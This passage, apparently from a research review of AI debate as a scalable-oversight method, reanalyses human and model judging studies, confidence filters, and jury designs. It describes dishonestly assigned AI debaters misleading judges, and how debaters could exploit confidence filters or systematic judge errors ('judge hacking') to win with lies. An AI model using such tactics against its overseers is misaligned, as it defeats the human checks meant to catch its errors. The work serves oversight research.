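After the sessions, judges' accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a statistically significant difference. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this benefit was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). But debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, and the benefit differed because consultancy misled mainstream judges and helped sceptical ones. The difference in benefit between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

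Sceptics also started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so a person's general view of the pandemic apparently had little to do with whether they judged a specific claim correctly. The study is good evidence that debate can help people who have opinions on a controversial subject. However, it is a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief, because neither group was mostly wrong to begin with.

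The formats differed most in how often they misled judges who had started with the right answer. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges who started out right and faced a dishonest consultant were still right at the end only 49% of the time.

As in earlier experiments, the result depends on how often the consultant is wrong. The published figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. At those rates, a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to better verdicts than debate did.

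Rahman and colleagues also compared calibration using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%. But some judges reported confidence below 40% in the answer they had just chosen. With two options, the chosen answer should get at least 50%, so these judges may have been rating how strongly they felt rather than giving a probability.

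### Ten technologies and 507 judges

María Victoria Carro led the 2025 study of debates on moral dilemmas. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, she and her colleagues looked for questions where a general belief would predict a specific mistake. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten specific questions about each.

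On the topic of supersonic aircraft, the true general belief is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has managed to do so reliably. A specific question is about American policy in the 1970s. The right answer is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The wrong answer is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Anyone who thinks such aircraft never existed will find the wrong answer more natural.

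Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three simultaneous turns of up to 100 words. They had no hidden text to quote from, and each had to argue from the general belief that matched its side. In one opening, the dishonest debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while the honest one cited Concorde's commercial service.

The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check, although the groups in the results add up to 493. Each person judged only one question. They first said which general belief they held, then chose a specific answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate or questioning a consultant, they answered and rated their confidence again. The team aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs in each group,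 and randomly removed some responses where the numbers were uneven.

The paper gives percentages, which can be converted to counts using the group sizes. The table shows the last two groups' answers just before they discussed the question with others.

| What the judge had | People | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 18 | 16 |
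| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 14 | 18 |

### How much the debates helped

The main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% in the second row. Of the 23 judges who changed their answer, 19 changed it to the right one. This is significant even after the team corrected for running many tests (*p* = 0.028).

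Debate raised the group's accuracy from below 50% to about 58% (53 right answers out of 92), which is not clearly better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, and a test against 50% gives a *p*-value of about 0.18.

This group began at 41%, while every other group began at 50 to 52%. The difference was probably due to chance, since no group had read anything before giving its first answer. Judges' general beliefs did predict their specific answers, since 29 of the 47 judges with the true belief began with the right answer, compared with 9 of the 45 with the false one. But a nearly even split between the two beliefs would not explain why this group started lower than the others. A group that starts unusually low also has more room to improve.

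Combining all three debate groups gives a better estimate, because they had done the same thing up to that point. Together, the 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final figure is clearly above 50% (*p* ≈ 0.002), so the debates seem to have helped, but by about 10 points instead of 16.

The paper doesn't directly test debate against consultancy for human judges, and a significant gain in only one format doesn't establish that the formats differ. The gap in final accuracy is 9 points for the main debate group (*p* ≈ 0.3) and 10 points for the three groups combined (*p* ≈ 0.14). The changes in accuracy differ more for the main group (*p* ≈ 0.03) than for the combined groups (*p* ≈ 0.10), which started with higher accuracy. With only 80 people in consultancy, the comparison is inconclusive.

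The counts show the same pattern as the COVID-19 study. Among judges who began with the right answer, 84% kept it after a debate (all three groups combined) and 56% kept it after consultancy. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after consultancy. So debate's advantage came from misleading fewer of the judges who were already right, and there is no sign that it was better at correcting judges who were wrong. No one opposes a consultant, whether a dishonest one is trying to talk a judge out of a correct answer or an honest one is trying to correct a mistaken judge.

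The study had no control group that answered the question twice with nothing in between. Some people change their answer when they think again, and if they did so at random, the accuracy of a group that started below 50% would drift upwards. Random changes can't account for most of the gain here. In the main debate group, 4 of the 38 judges who started with the right answer abandoned it. At that rate, about 6 of the 54 who started with a wrong answer would have switched, but 19 did. The design can't show whether judges improved because of the exchange, the facts in it or just extra thought. A group that read a neutral paragraph on the topic would help separate these explanations. Having to commit to an answer first may also have made some judges reluctant to change it.

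The choice of questions may have favoured the honest debater. In all ten topics the true general belief is that the achievement is real, so an honest debater could usually name an example such as Concorde. A judge who was simply optimistic about technology would also have done well. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialist checked them. At least one is debatable, because whether 3D printing can fabricate human organs depends on what counts as an organ.

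The team also tested whether the effects of a debate extend to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate group. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with either full transfer or none. The two questions may also have differed in difficulty.

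### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A supervisor can choose to act only on verdicts that judges are confident in. Carro's team calculated how this would affect accuracy. Without a filter, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Keeping only those with confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy to 74.0%, and a threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0%.

The higher threshold leaves only 27.6% of the verdicts. Out of 100, the supervisor would keep about 28, of which 7 would be wrong, and set aside 72, of which about 41 would be right. This works well if mistakes are serious and the supervisor has another way to settle the remaining questions. It is less useful for training, because most debates would produce no reward, and the ones that did might mostly concern easier questions.

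The most confident quarter of judges were still wrong a quarter of the time, so they were overconfident, like the most confident judges in the live debates of 2023. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, the largest increase for any single-judge format, while accuracy fell slightly, so a supervisor who used confidence to choose between formats would have picked the wrong one.

Debaters could also learn to exploit a confidence filter in training. If they are rewarded only for confident verdicts, a dishonest debater gains nothing by leaving the judge uncertain and has an incentive to look for lies that people believe strongly. These debaters had not trained against the judges, so the 75% figure does not measure how well the filter would work after such training.

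### Models as judges

Carro's team gave the same debates to eight models. With no instructions about what to believe, they started with far more knowledge than the human judges:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
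| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The paper's title is too sweeping as a summary of this. GPT-5.2 improved, three of the other large models hardly changed, and all five had much less to gain than people who began near 50%. The small models did worse after reading debates, but argument order explains much of that. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the honest argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. It was mostly choosing by position, which says little about how persuasive the lies were. (In the sequential debates of 2025, a different model had favoured the second speaker.)

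To imitate judges who start out wrong, the team also assigned each model a general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and from 13% to 8% when it was false, so debate made it follow its instructions more closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief, improved from 4% to 20%. These changes are hard to interpret because the prompt told models to ignore their general knowledge and keep the assigned view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stayed wrong may just have been following the first instruction.

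Rahman and colleagues had also given GPT-4o personas, with beliefs, an age, a political outlook and other traits copied from their human judges. GPT-4o judged 78.5% of debates correctly with these personas and 69.8% without them, while the human judges got 70.1% right. But the personas didn't make it judge more like those people. After debates, it agreed with them on 66% of claims with a persona and 68% without one. Simulated judges of this kind are therefore a poor substitute for human judges in testing how people with strong opinions respond to debate.

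### The case for a jury

Several judges might catch errors that one judge would miss. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that both the institute's outline of a safety argument for debate and Anthropic's research agenda treat systematic human error as a weak point. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a mistake that judges always make.

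According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury might prevent this. They also consider it crucial to test judges on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, rather than on average claims.

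An invented example shows why that matters. Say a judge is wrong about 1% of claims, always the same ones, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 claims. The chance that at least one of them is a claim the judge gets wrong is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If three judges are each wrong about 1% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong about a given claim only 0.03% of the time. The debater's chance of finding such a claim then falls from 63% to about 3%. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the panel doesn't help and the chance stays at 63%.

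For any panel of *K* judges, *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that mark answers as right or wrong, gives the variance of the share of wrong votes as

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

Here *ε* is each judge's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *K* judges therefore reduce this variance only as much as *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges would. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At those correlations, seven copies of a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to about 1.04 independent judges, and seven copies of a MiniMax judge to about 1.4.

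Using different models on a panel does not help much. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%. Neither study used debates between assigned sides, but the correlations come from the judges, so they are likely to be a problem in debate too.

### Voting, discussion and forced agreement

Carro's team compared four ways to combine judges. This table shows accuracy before the debate, after the debate, and after the discussion if there was one. Each model panel consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, two on one side and one on the other.

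| Method | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 43.1% → 62.5% | 50.5% → 53.8% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% → 65.3% | 52.5% → 55.3% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | 52.0% → 63.0% → 62.2% | 51.1% → 50.5% → 50.0% |
| Discussion until all agree | not tested | 50.8% → 49.0% → 44.0% |

The researchers sorted 216 human judges into groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the votes of the 72 groups afterwards. The members of a group never met. Both gains are significant (*p* = 0.028), but their size is misleading because voting makes a group less accurate than its individual judges when those judges are right less than half the time, so the votes started from an artificially low level.

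It makes more sense to compare the final vote with a single judge. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

The judges' combined accuracy after debates was 58.6%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the majority vote achieved. This suggests that the judges didn't all make the same mistakes. But tripling the number of judges raised accuracy by only about four points, and the same assumption predicts roughly 68% for seven judges. Weighting votes by confidence produced a net gain of two correct results among 72 groups, too few to show that weighting helps.

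Group discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. After debates, 127 people talked in groups of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy fell by less than a point. Among people who instead talked to two models, one arguing for each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

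Forcing the models to agree was the worst option. Accuracy fell significantly during the discussion, by 5 points, mostly in panels whose majority had been given the true belief. The scoring may explain part of the drop, since the team counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. But judges also gave in to the majority. A model that was outvoted after the debate switched sides 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% of the time when it didn't.

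These results fit the argument about shared errors fairly well. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy. Discussion among seven copies of Claude lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, while discussion among seven judges drawn from five models raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, outvoted judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong (16.5% compared with 8.6%), though this difference could be due to chance. In the mixed panels, outvoted judges who were wrong gave in more often (27.8% compared with 11.1%).

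The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. Reading the debate had first lowered their accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, so their net gain from the whole procedure was only 3 points.

Weighting votes by confidence is riskier with model judges than with human ones. When Claude had a false belief, it was usually less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so weighting would give the wrong answers more influence.

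The team didn't test mixed panels that vote without discussion, which is the most direct way to use judges whose errors differ. The debaters also argued for fixed statements, so they couldn't search for the claims that a particular panel judged worst. An experiment on judge hacking would let debaters search for those claims, then compare a single judge with a mixed panel on them.
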